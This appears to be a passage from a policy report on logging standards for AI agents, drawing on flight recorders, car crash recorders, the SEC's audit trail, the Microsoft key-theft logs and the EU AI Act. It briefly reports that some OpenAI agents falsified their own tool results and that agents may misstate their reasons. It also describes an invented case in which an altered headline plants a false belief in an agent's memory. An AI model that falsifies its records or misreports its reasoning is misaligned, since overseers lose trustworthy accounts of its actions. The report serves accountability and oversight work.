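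The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, in mid-June. Its security team had written a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to analyse MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the logged events contained an unexpected application identifier. The department could see them because it had bought a licence that included Microsoft's premium auditing service, without which customers had no access to the log.

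Differences in format had nothing to do with this, because Microsoft defined the log for all its customers. A perfect shared schema would have been useless to an agency whose licence didn't include the data. Detection also depended on the department's staff, who investigated even though the rule had raised false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal. They contacted Microsoft the next day.

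Microsoft also lacked some records. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key and was still investigating them nine months later, without the logs to establish how or when it had happened. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that the hackers had found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that the key had ever been in such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The start of the intrusion is also uncertain. The earliest known access was on 15 May, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so there may have been earlier access that it could no longer detect.

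One problem was that customers' logs didn't show which tokens came from the same login, which made the intruders harder to follow. A better record format could have fixed that.

The Board's main remedy for logging was a standard for access to logs rather than for the names used in them. It recommended that cloud companies agree on a minimum level of default logging, covering all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own. Customers would get these logs at no extra charge, and the provider would keep them for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, the Board wanted logs kept for as long as the key was in use and for at least two years after it expired.

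OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents contain no terms on access or retention. A company whose trace holds only a `response_id` is in much the same position as an agency without the premium licence. The vendor holds the rest of the record, and adding fields to the company's trace format wouldn't change the terms on which the vendor releases it.

### Four conditions, applied to agents

Four conditions recur in these contests: a neutral host, working code, large companies or customers with a reason to use the format, and a migration path.

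| Format | Neutral host | Working code | Large users or backers | Migration path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | From the start | Inherited from both older projects | Google, Microsoft, Uber | Bridges and a two-year guarantee | Replaced both, over about four years |
| Syslog, 2009 version | IETF | Yes | None able to make device makers switch | Conversion advice; old priority number kept | Coexists with the older practice |
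| Common Event Expression | MITRE | Some open-source support | One government sponsor | Could travel inside syslog | Abandoned |
| OCSF | Only after two years | Yes, in commercial products | Amazon, Splunk, IBM | Converters | Widely used, alongside rivals |

Four cases are too few to separate the conditions reliably, and other people might choose different cases. Still, a neutral host looks least decisive, since Common Event Expression had one and failed. A migration path doesn't distinguish success from failure either. Commercial use seems to matter most. It also helps if somebody can switch off the old format. The leaders of OpenCensus could archive their own code, but nobody could switch off the old format on millions of routers.

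For ordinary agent traces, the OpenTelemetry conventions meet all four conditions. They have the same host as the rest of the project and plenty of working instrumentation. Anthropic and others export the format because their customers already have backends that read it, and the normalizer converts OpenInference and OpenLLMetry traces to it. Old formats should also be easier to retire than syslog was, because most agent instrumentation consists of libraries that developers can update. The in-house formats that Groves left ungraded are the most likely to remain in use, since no outside project can archive them.

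The audit records described earlier are much further behind. Most are drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and their working code is mostly prototypes. Their biggest weakness is that few companies yet sell a product that customers would miss if the format disappeared, a problem that probably also hurt Common Event Expression.

A large customer could change this by refusing to buy agents that don't record approvals. The US government was in a position to do something similar over email logs, but the Board made its recommendation only after the intrusion.

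The cases offer mixed evidence on the danger of settling on a standard early. Syslog is the best evidence for that danger, since the format spread because it required so little and was still in use decades later. OpenTelemetry and OCSF show that a standard can grow after adoption, but they mostly added new kinds of data, which existing users could ignore. Requiring an approval field or a signature on every payment would make existing users change what they do, which is closer to what Gerhards attempted.

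### Where the comparison fails

All these older formats describe software that follows written rules. If a mail server refuses a login, an engineer can usually find the code that refused it, and the same input to the same version will normally produce the same result. A short log entry is enough because the engineer can find the rest of the explanation in the code. When a model sends £40 to the wrong customer, no line of code contains the decision, so an investigator needs at least the text the model received.

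The Microsoft case qualifies this a little. The software was conventional, but Microsoft could not work out how the key had leaked because the company lacked a record of what had happened to it. Deterministic code is a great help to investigators only when they know what went into it.

Agent records are also far larger than system log messages. Gerhards only requires receivers to accept messages of up to 480 bytes, and recommends staying within that limit for troubleshooting. A message of that size can record that a refund tool ran, but the instructions, order details and conversation behind the refund could easily run to thousands of words, many of them about the customer. Administrators managed for decades with system logs that held little detail, but that is weak evidence that agent traces with little detail will be enough.

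The source of tampering also differs. Gerhards worried about attackers who intercept, alter or replay messages on their way to the collector. He had no need to consider a program that deliberately falsifies its own record, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their tool results. An encrypted connection, his main protection for messages in transit, would have delivered those false results intact.

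## Recorders specified by regulators: aircraft, cars and stock markets

In most of those contests, companies decided what their logs should contain, but in some industries US regulators have decided. They have set the contents of flight recorders since 1957 and of crash recorders in cars since 2006. In 2012 they required a single record of all orders in the country's stock and options markets.

### From five parameters to 88

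A flight data recorder stores measurements, called parameters, in a case built to survive a crash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, first required one in 1957. According to Invention & Technology, the rule covered aircraft heavier than 12,500 pounds that carried passengers above 25,000 feet. It required five parameters: airspeed, altitude, heading, vertical acceleration and time. Investigators can use these to plot where an aircraft went, but not to determine what the pilots or the controls did.

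The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later raised the number, mostly for newer aircraft.

| Rules in force | Minimum number of parameters |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 5 |
| Early 1995 | 5, 17 or 31, depending on the age of the aircraft and its design; the 5 was due to become 11 that May |
| 1997 | 18 to 88, depending on when the maker built the aircraft |
| 2008 | Three more for newer Boeing 737s |

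Recording requirements depended on when an aircraft's design was approved as well as when the aircraft was built. A Boeing 737 built in 1988 could still fly with a recorder that captured five parameters in early 1995, because the FAA had approved the 737's design in the 1960s.

### Two crashes without a rudder position

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines flight 585, a 737, rolled sharply on its approach to Colorado Springs and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. On 8 September 1994 USAir flight 427, also a 737, crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132.

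The United recorder captured five parameters. USAir's captured 11, because the airline had upgraded it to a stricter standard ahead of the 1995 deadline. But neither captured the position of the rudder (the movable surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right), which was the measurement investigators most needed.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) explains the gap. It is a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Most earlier investigations had concerned wind shear, runway overruns and flights into terrain, so regulators had required measurements of the aircraft's performance rather than of its controls. A standard for agent traces that grew out of debugging could easily have a similar gap.

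The letter also describes two accidents from 1994 in which the recorders held much more.

| Accident | Parameters | What investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| United 585 | 5 | No probable cause in the 1992 report; a revised report in 2001 |
| USAir 427 | 11 | Probable cause after four and a half years |
| ATR-72 at Roselawn, Indiana | 98 | The key events, within hours of receiving the recorder |
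| Saab 340B in Louisiana | 128 | The power levers had moved to a position that the manual forbids in flight |

The ATR's data showed that its ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll, had moved almost as far as they could within a quarter of a second of the autopilot disengaging. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days. The Saab's data let investigators rule out a propeller fault that had affected a similar aircraft. In both cases, the manufacturers and the airline had chosen to record more than the law required.

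These were different accidents, and the NTSB had not yet settled the ATR's probable cause when it wrote the letter, so the number of parameters can't explain the whole difference. Incidents involving other 737s are a fairer comparison. The NTSB investigated 12 cases of odd rudder activity or uncommanded rolling, all in aircraft that had to record only five parameters, and had little evidence besides the crews' memories. Air France had three rudder incidents with its 737s in 1993, and French investigators had about 206 parameters for each.

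Those figures came from quick access recorders, which airlines use to find maintenance faults and which aren't built to survive a crash. The maintenance record held far more information than the one the law required. Similarly, an investigator can learn more from a debugging trace with content capture turned on than from a signed audit record that holds only hashes.

For USAir 427, investigators had to make up for the missing data with computer simulations, flight tests in another aircraft's wake, and examinations of hardware from dozens of aircraft, according to the NTSB. In March 1999 they concluded that the rudder had moved as far as it could go and that the crew had lost control as a result. Boeing had argued in its submission, which AVweb's *USAir 427* summarises, that the recorder data could not prove definitively what had happened. The NTSB's revised report on the United crash, *Uncontrolled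 Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), came ten years after the accident.

### How long the rules took to change

In its February 1995 letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to require that, by the end of that year, every 737 also record lateral acceleration, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. It estimated the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 per aircraft. For a wider upgrade of older airliners, it divided the highest estimate, $70,000 per aircraft, by the number of passengers an aircraft would carry in ten years. With 150 seats, 65% of them full, and three departures a day, an aircraft would carry about 1.07 million people, so the upgrade would cost less than 7 cents per passenger.

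The FAA agreed on the parameters but not the deadline. Its *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) explained that meeting the deadline would have grounded many aircraft, and that some might have needed a second upgrade once broader rules arrived. The FAA set up a working group of airlines, manufacturers and pilots, which met for several months but sent no formal recommendation. The final rule came in July 1997, 29 months after the NTSB's letter and more than six years after the United crash.

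Manufacturers raised objections that a standard for agents could also face. Avro, which made regional jets, complained that the list of parameters seemed designed around one type of aircraft with a small number of accidents. The FAA replied that the parameters concerned functions that all aircraft have. Embraer wanted to record either the pilot's input or the position of the control surface, as the old rules allowed if one could be derived from the other. The FAA insisted on both because the NTSB had found that in some failures of the 737 the surface could move independently of the pilot's controls. Similarly, a record of an agent's request for a refund doesn't show that the refund was made.

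The 88 parameters still left gaps. In 1999 the NTSB asked for 737s to record more data, including the status of the yaw damper, a system that moves the rudder without the pilot. The FAA proposed a rule that November and finished it nine years later. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2008), covers only 737s built after 18 August 2000, which Boeing had already equipped to record the extra data. The FAA dropped the proposed requirement to upgrade older aircraft because it would have cost an average of $160,000 each, or $425,000 for those without a suitable data unit.

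By then the original rudder system was being replaced. Poor records had delayed an explanation, but the FAA had ordered design changes in June 1997, almost two years before the NTSB published its conclusion about USAir 427. In 2002 the FAA ordered operators to install a new system. An airline association counted nine rudder events in about 57 million flight hours between 1991 and 1999, and none in the next 74 million or so.

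### Cars: a rule for those that have a recorder

An event data recorder in a car keeps a short record of the moments around a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule codified at 49 CFR Part 563, sets uniform requirements for the accuracy, collection, storage, survival and retrieval of the data. The rule applies only to cars fitted with a recorder, and it doesn't require manufacturers to fit one.

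Almost all new cars have a recorder anyway, so applying the rule only to cars that have one has done little harm. The same condition could do more harm with AI agents, because a law that specified the contents of traces only for companies that kept them would give a company with something to hide a reason to keep none.

Under the original rule, a recorder takes readings twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash. The NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) increased this to ten times a second for 20 seconds, which raises the number of readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200. At 60 miles per hour, the longer recording covers about 536 metres of travel instead of 134. At that speed, a car travels more than 13 metres between readings at the old rate, so the recorder could miss a brief touch of the brakes.

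Congress had ordered the change in the FAST Act of 2015, which required NHTSA to study how many seconds of data crash investigators need. Research for the agency found that five seconds could be too short to capture what a driver did before a crash. NHTSA proposed the longer period in 2022 and adopted it in December 2024, with a compliance deadline of September 2027.

Carmakers and an engineering society then petitioned for more time (NHTSA, 2026), and the agency agreed in May 2026. The new schedule starts with 25% of the vehicles built in the year from September 2028 and reaches 100% in September 2031 (TÜV Rheinland, *USA*). Full compliance will come 25 years after the original rule and almost 16 years after Congress acted, for a change that mainly makes an existing record longer and its readings more frequent.

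### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Stock market regulators have to join records from many companies, so their problem is the most similar of the three to cross-vendor incident analysis. An order to buy shares may pass through several brokers before it reaches an exchange, and the same trader may use several exchanges at once.

For decades, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked brokers for trading data on blue paper forms known as blue sheets. An electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. Brokers' and exchanges' own regulatory bodies added separate audit trails for shares and options after settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error. Staff had to translate them into one format and could link records only where the sources shared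 suitable "key fields".

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives* says this "flash crash" prompted the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. The SEC gives a broader explanation, that trading had become fast, electronic and spread over many venues. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build the CAT together.

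The CAT records an order's origin, each transfer between firms, any change or cancellation, and the final trade. Suppose an investor sends an order to broker A, which passes it to broker B, which sends it to an exchange:

1. Each firm reports its own events and gives the order its own identifier.
2. Broker A reports sending the order, and broker B reports receiving it.
3. A central repository links the neighbouring reports, one after another, into a chain.
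4. The repository gives the whole chain a single identifier, the CAT-Order-ID.

The CAT's repository puts the chain together afterwards, so unlike Trace Context, the CAT doesn't need every firm to pass along the same identifier. Both sides must report each transfer, so a missing or false report from one firm should conflict with the other firm's. This depends on a central body that can require everyone to report, which no group of AI vendors has.

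The CAT also differs in content from the blue sheets, which cover only completed trades. In spoofing, a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are executed. Even an accurate blue sheet omits these orders.

### Fourteen years and $248 million a year

The SEC proposed the rule in May 2010 and adopted it in July 2012, according to SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023). The SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in phases under a 2020 order, and the exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the flash crash.

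Running the Consolidated Audit Trail cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The plan had assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. A requirement to keep full traces of every agent run would likely create a similar problem with volume, since agents can multiply their own activity much as trading programs did.

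Privacy objections changed what the CAT contains. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting the most sensitive items in 2020 and most of the others for US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made those changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer data they already held. Regulators can still follow one customer's trading through a coded identifier, but they have to ask brokers for the customer's name, often through the old blue sheet system.

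Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC's own lapse with sensitive data had added to the pressure. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Congress never authorised the system.

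The main lawsuits have been about who pays for the system. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on sharing the costs but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, which the same opponents, the American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities, also challenged. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) describes a brief from another trade group on whether the court should stop the exchanges from collecting fees before it rules on the order.

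On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

The proposal would also require clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, or within one second for manual orders. Clocks at two firms that meet the 50-millisecond limit could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. That would be accurate enough to put the steps of the refund in order, since the shortest lasted 300 milliseconds.

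### Who chooses, holds and reads the data

| | Aircraft | Cars | Stock markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the fields | The FAA, largely on the NTSB's advice | NHTSA | The SEC set a minimum; the exchanges wrote the detailed plan |
| Who holds the data | The airline, until investigators take the recorder | The car's owner or lessee | A central repository that the exchanges pay a contractor to run |
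| Who may read it | Accident investigators, and airlines for safety work | The owner, or others with consent, a court order or another legal exception | The SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff |
| What led to revision | Accidents that investigators couldn't explain | An act of Congress, then industry petitions | Costs, privacy objections and lawsuits |

Car owners' rights come from the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, part of the FAST Act. Its exceptions include federal safety investigations and emergency medical care.

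Limits on how regulators use a record can make companies more willing to keep it. In 1987 the FAA promised not to use cockpit voice recordings to fine operators or act against their certificates, to encourage operators to install voice recorders where no rule required them. A company deciding whether to keep its AI agents' full conversations has similar worries about how others might use them. However, a regulator that makes such a promise gives up some of its best evidence of wrongdoing.

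Control of the CAT also affected how it developed. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that governs it. According to Katten, a law firm, critics say this gives groups that own several exchanges too much influence over its budget and design. The SEC's proposal would end that arrangement, but would put the SEC in charge of a database that critics already consider too dangerous for it to hold.

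### Whether the weak first standards got in the way

The five-parameter rule of 1957 probably helped the FAA to require 88 parameters 40 years later. Airliners already carried a recorder, investigators knew how to use one, and each failed investigation gave them a specific measurement to ask for. Companies were also free to record more than the minimum, as with the 98 parameters on the ATR.

In 1995, about 79% of US-registered 737s dated from before May 1989 and still had to record only the original five parameters. Adding parameters to a new design cost very little, but the NTSB estimated that upgrading an older aircraft could cost $25,000 to $70,000, partly because each new sensor needed its own wiring. Aircraft with a digital data bus, a shared channel that already carries readings from many sensors, were cheaper to upgrade.

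Agent software is more like the second kind of aircraft. The refund's amount, the payment tool's response and any approval given through the harness already pass through the software, so recording them requires a software update rather than new hardware. The aviation precedent is therefore more encouraging for agents than it first appears, although the CAT shows that data that is cheap to collect can still be expensive to store and cause disputes over privacy.

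The stock market's older records did not block the CAT either. The brokers' regulator, FINRA, retired its share-order audit trail in September 2021, once it had checked that the CAT's data were accurate and reliable enough. But the blue sheets remain, and regulators now need them more than the 2016 plan intended because the CAT stopped holding customers' names after it was already running.

Each of these changes depended on an authority that could order it. In aviation, they also depended on an independent investigator whose job included reporting what the recorder had failed to capture. The investigators who examined OpenAI's transcripts needed the company's agreement on their questions, and no regulator was obliged to act on the gaps they found, such as missing times for individual actions. Without an investigator in a position like the NTSB's, a weak standard for agent traces could last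 longer than the weak standard for recorders did.

The NTSB also tried to keep its list from becoming out of date. Its 1995 proposal called for assessing each aircraft type for novel features and recording extra parameters to cover them. It also wanted data from sources that investigators could match accurately to what the crew had seen on their displays. For the refund agent, this would mean keeping the order record as the model received it.

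## What law and formal standards require of AI logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to log what some AI systems do. The FAA gave airlines a list of measurements to record, but the Act, with one exception, doesn't list what the logs must contain. Standards bodies are working out the detail, but their drafts so far don't set a common format either.

### Which systems must keep logs

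The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use or because they are safety components of regulated products. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, gives three examples in its guide to the logging rules: a system that evaluates employees for promotion, one that delivers insulin, and one that recognises faces to record attendance at work. A shop's refund agent would not normally be high-risk.

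The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A shop that built and used its own agent would be both.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

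The law lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Verifiers must be recorded because another article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

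For every other high-risk system, Article 12 specifies no fields. It doesn't mention the model's version, the input, the output, the person who approved an action, or an identifier that would link one company's log to another's. It also doesn't mention protecting logs against editing. A provider may need several of these to achieve the three purposes, but has to work out which ones itself.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended the same minimum for cloud logs, while Sharif's draft recommends twelve months for high-risk agents.

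Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the shop's trace holds a `response_id` and the model vendor deletes the text after a month, the shop may still have kept every log it had to. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly addresses this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The shop could use such an agreement to have the vendor keep the text for six months.

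That would help preserve records across companies even if they don't share a format. But the two companies negotiate the terms, and a small company has little bargaining power with a large model vendor. The duty also doesn't apply to suppliers of publicly available open-source tools, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

### Who can demand the logs

*Article 21*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a competent authority make a reasoned request to the provider for access to the automatically generated logs. This covers only logs the provider controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* has no equivalent clause for deployers, but requires them to cooperate with any action an authority takes concerning the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

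The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not list logs, so an authority that wants them would rely on Article 21 or its general powers over products.

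The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over a narrower group. It supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model. An agent Anthropic built on Claude would normally fall under the AI Office, while an agent the shop built on Claude would fall under a national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, appoint independent experts and order a company to retain whatever data the Office considers necessary. A retention order can't recover a trace the company has already deleted, but it can stop the company from deleting the rest under a 30-day retention period during an investigation.

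None of these articles gives the customer, the payment processor or an independent researcher a right to the logs. The three investigators who visited OpenAI would have needed either an invitation from the company or appointment by an authority.

### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

Companies don't have to comply with the logging duties yet. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that deadline the European Parliament and Council moved it to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 21 or 26.

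It cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as among the main reasons for the delay. Vague legal duties are hard to follow without a technical standard, so the lack of one helped postpone the duties by 16 months for the first group.

A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless the provider later makes significant changes to its design. A provider that sells even one copy of a system in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

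US flight recorder rules were similarly lenient towards older designs. Agents change much faster than aircraft, so most will probably lose the exemption sooner. It is less clear whether replacing a model with its next version would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a provider could replace the model that makes an agent's decisions and still have no duty to log those decisions.

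### How a standard can become the ceiling

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write standards for the Act at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the catalogue entry for one of the drafts, explains that once a standard is cited in the Official Journal of the EU, products that conform to it have a presumption of conformity. An authority starts by assuming that such a product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show by other means that its logs are adequate.

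A company may legally log more than the standard requires, but it has little reason to. Each additional field costs money to store, may contain personal data and could become evidence against the company. An authority that wanted an additional field would have to explain why a system built to the recognised standard was still inadequate.

The Act itself adds to the pressure on some manufacturers to follow the logging standard. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements, including logging. Following the logging standard could therefore save the cost of an outside assessor.

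No logging standard has this status yet, so it is only a prediction that companies will treat one as a ceiling. How much that would matter depends on what the standards contain.

### ISO/IEC 24970

The main technical text is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. In the 2025 draft, risk determines what to log. The provider decides which events are relevant and has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft does not fix a list of events because, according to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The history of flight recorders supports this, since regulators learned from crashes which measurements they needed. But the FAA then added those measurements to a mandatory list.

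The draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Monitoring triggers include unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs. For the refund agent, the customer's message, a staff member's decision to approve the payment, and the payment itself would all be triggers.

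The VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes what each entry must contain. Most of the required content concerns errors: the code, message, severity and impact of an error, followed by the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, the escalation and the recovery. The summary also mentions times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Such a record would be good for investigating a payment tool that crashed, but less useful if the tool ran normally and sent £40 to the wrong customer, because the software would have no error to report. The draft also has a separate clause of recommended information, which a company could leave out and still conform.

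The VDE says that a third party receiving data must have permission and be able to guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. These are sensible conditions for sharing a customer's data, but they don't entitle anyone to receive it.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 24970, the part most relevant to fragmentation, suggests a structure for log data, called an information model. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the contents list of the German edition, labels the annex "informativ", which means that it offers guidance and a company can conform without using it. The VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and produce logs that no single program can read.

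The draft does require each company to document the data structures it uses. This would help an investigator who has to write a converter, especially for a company's in-house format.

### prEN 18229-1

A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), connects the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 to the law. It makes the standard part of its own requirements and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO develops the technical content, and CEN builds on it instead of writing a rival text.

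The European draft is more specific than Article 12. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a provider might have to log a missing identity check before a refund. It requires providers to keep reassessing which events they record. It also links the extent of logging to the possible harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until people could identify the harm and trace it to its cause. A system that chooses insulin doses poorly might cause damage that takes years to appear, so six months would be far too short.

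The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator would like. For the purposes of Article 12, the logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A refund agent that paid the wrong customer might pass both tests, since it was the right version and was issuing refunds. The definition doesn't require the logs to show why the agent chose that customer.

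Harm is also defined narrowly, as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of these. Losing £40 might not qualify, but sending a customer's details to a stranger could.

Both texts were still drafts in June 2026. Smith reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment on 28 May. The catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Even after publication, a standard would create a presumption of conformity only once it was cited in the Official Journal. If there were a delay of little more than six months, the first logging duties would take effect before either standard created that presumption.

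### The refund trace as a legal record

Suppose the law did class the refund agent as high-risk. The shop has installed OpenTelemetry instrumentation and left every setting at its default.

| Requirement | Source | What the default trace provides |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | Article 12 | Yes, for every step that the instrumentation covers |
| Help identify risky situations | Article 12 | Errors and delays, but not a wrong refund that ran normally |
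| Help identify substantial changes | Article 12 | The agent's version, if the shop supplies one; no sign of new instructions |
| Help monitor the system in use | Article 12 | Speed, failures and token counts, but not whether refunds were correct |
| Keep logs for six months | Articles 19 and 26 | Depends on the backend's settings |
| Record retries after an error | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | Uncertain, because one model-call span can cover several attempts |
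| Record human oversight | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | No standard field for an approval |
| Protect the logs | Both drafts | Outside the conventions |

The shop could argue that this is enough, because Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". No court has yet decided what that means for an agent. The argument looks weak for a system that moves money, since the trace contains neither the amount nor the recipient.

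AESIA sets a higher standard in its guide, which is not legally binding. It lists 19 attributes that a record often contains. The default refund trace has some of them, including an identifier, timestamps, response times and links to related records. It lacks the input data and their source, the output, and who had authorisation. For the promotion system, AESIA also suggests recording each decision people made in response to the system's evaluation, and their justification for it. An OpenTelemetry trace has no standard place for these decisions and justifications.

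Turning on content capture would fill most of these gaps. If the shop also added a custom field for approvals, kept every payment trace for six months and restricted who could edit them, its records would probably satisfy Article 12 and much of the two drafts. OpenTelemetry is therefore compatible with the law, but a shop that relies on its defaults may not comply. Article 12 does not explicitly require the signatures and hash chains described earlier.

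The extra content would be subject to data protection law, which can require the shop to delete it sooner. Even a compliant log might be hard to connect to what the agent did. Kainan and Hershman reviewed the regulatory duties that apply to coding agents and found none that requires linking an agent's session to the code change it produced. Similarly, the shop could keep six months of traces and a separate list of refunds with no shared identifier.

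### US rules for financial records

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 12. Its most detailed record-keeping rules cover particular industries, especially finance, and apply whether a person or a program made the decision. Brokers must keep records of their business and report their orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Since 2022, the SEC has let them protect electronic records either by using storage that nobody can overwrite or by keeping an audit trail of every change and deletion. Article 12 doesn't require either protection.

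*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, argues that these rules depend on assumptions that agents break. Regulators could assume that a firm had written down the logic behind a trade, that its books recorded the system's whole state, and that an approved version would make the same decision given the same inputs. But an agent may misstate its reasons, carry a false belief in its memory from one session to the next, and give different answers to the same question.

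They illustrate this with an invented trade. On day 1 an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The order records would show both purchases, their times and who placed them, but not the headline or the stored belief, so a reviewer couldn't tell that one false input led to both orders.

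US bank regulators have not yet closed this gap. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should test and monitor the models they use. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. In the EU, by contrast, a bank that used an agent to judge whether people qualified for loans would have to keep the agent's logs with its other financial records once the high-risk rules apply.

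Neither approach yet gives supervisors a full account of a decision. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trade. Their survey covers published research, some of which they could read only in summary, so firms may keep better records privately. They also point out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for the intent behind an order or the time when an input was current. The refund agent has the same problem if the shop corrects a customer's record an hour after the payment, because anyone who later reads the database would see the corrected name.

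Financial records have an advantage over most agent traces because another party usually keeps a matching set. In the invented trade, the agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong without trusting the agent or the firm that runs it.

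## How an early standard becomes hard to change

Companies choose their own formats for agent traces because neither the EU's AI Act nor the draft standards that support it prescribe one. Each choice depends partly on what others use, since a trace is more useful when more tools can read it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1980s but disagree about how often users get stuck with a standard they would all like to leave.

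### A hundred tools and two formats

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote the most that a buyer would pay for a product as

r + v(yᵉ)

Here r is what the product is worth to the buyer on its own, yᵉ is the number of people the buyer expects to use compatible products, and v converts that number into a value. Buyers have to rely on expectations because they choose before they know how many others will join. If they expect one product to dominate, they will pay more for it, and it will then dominate.

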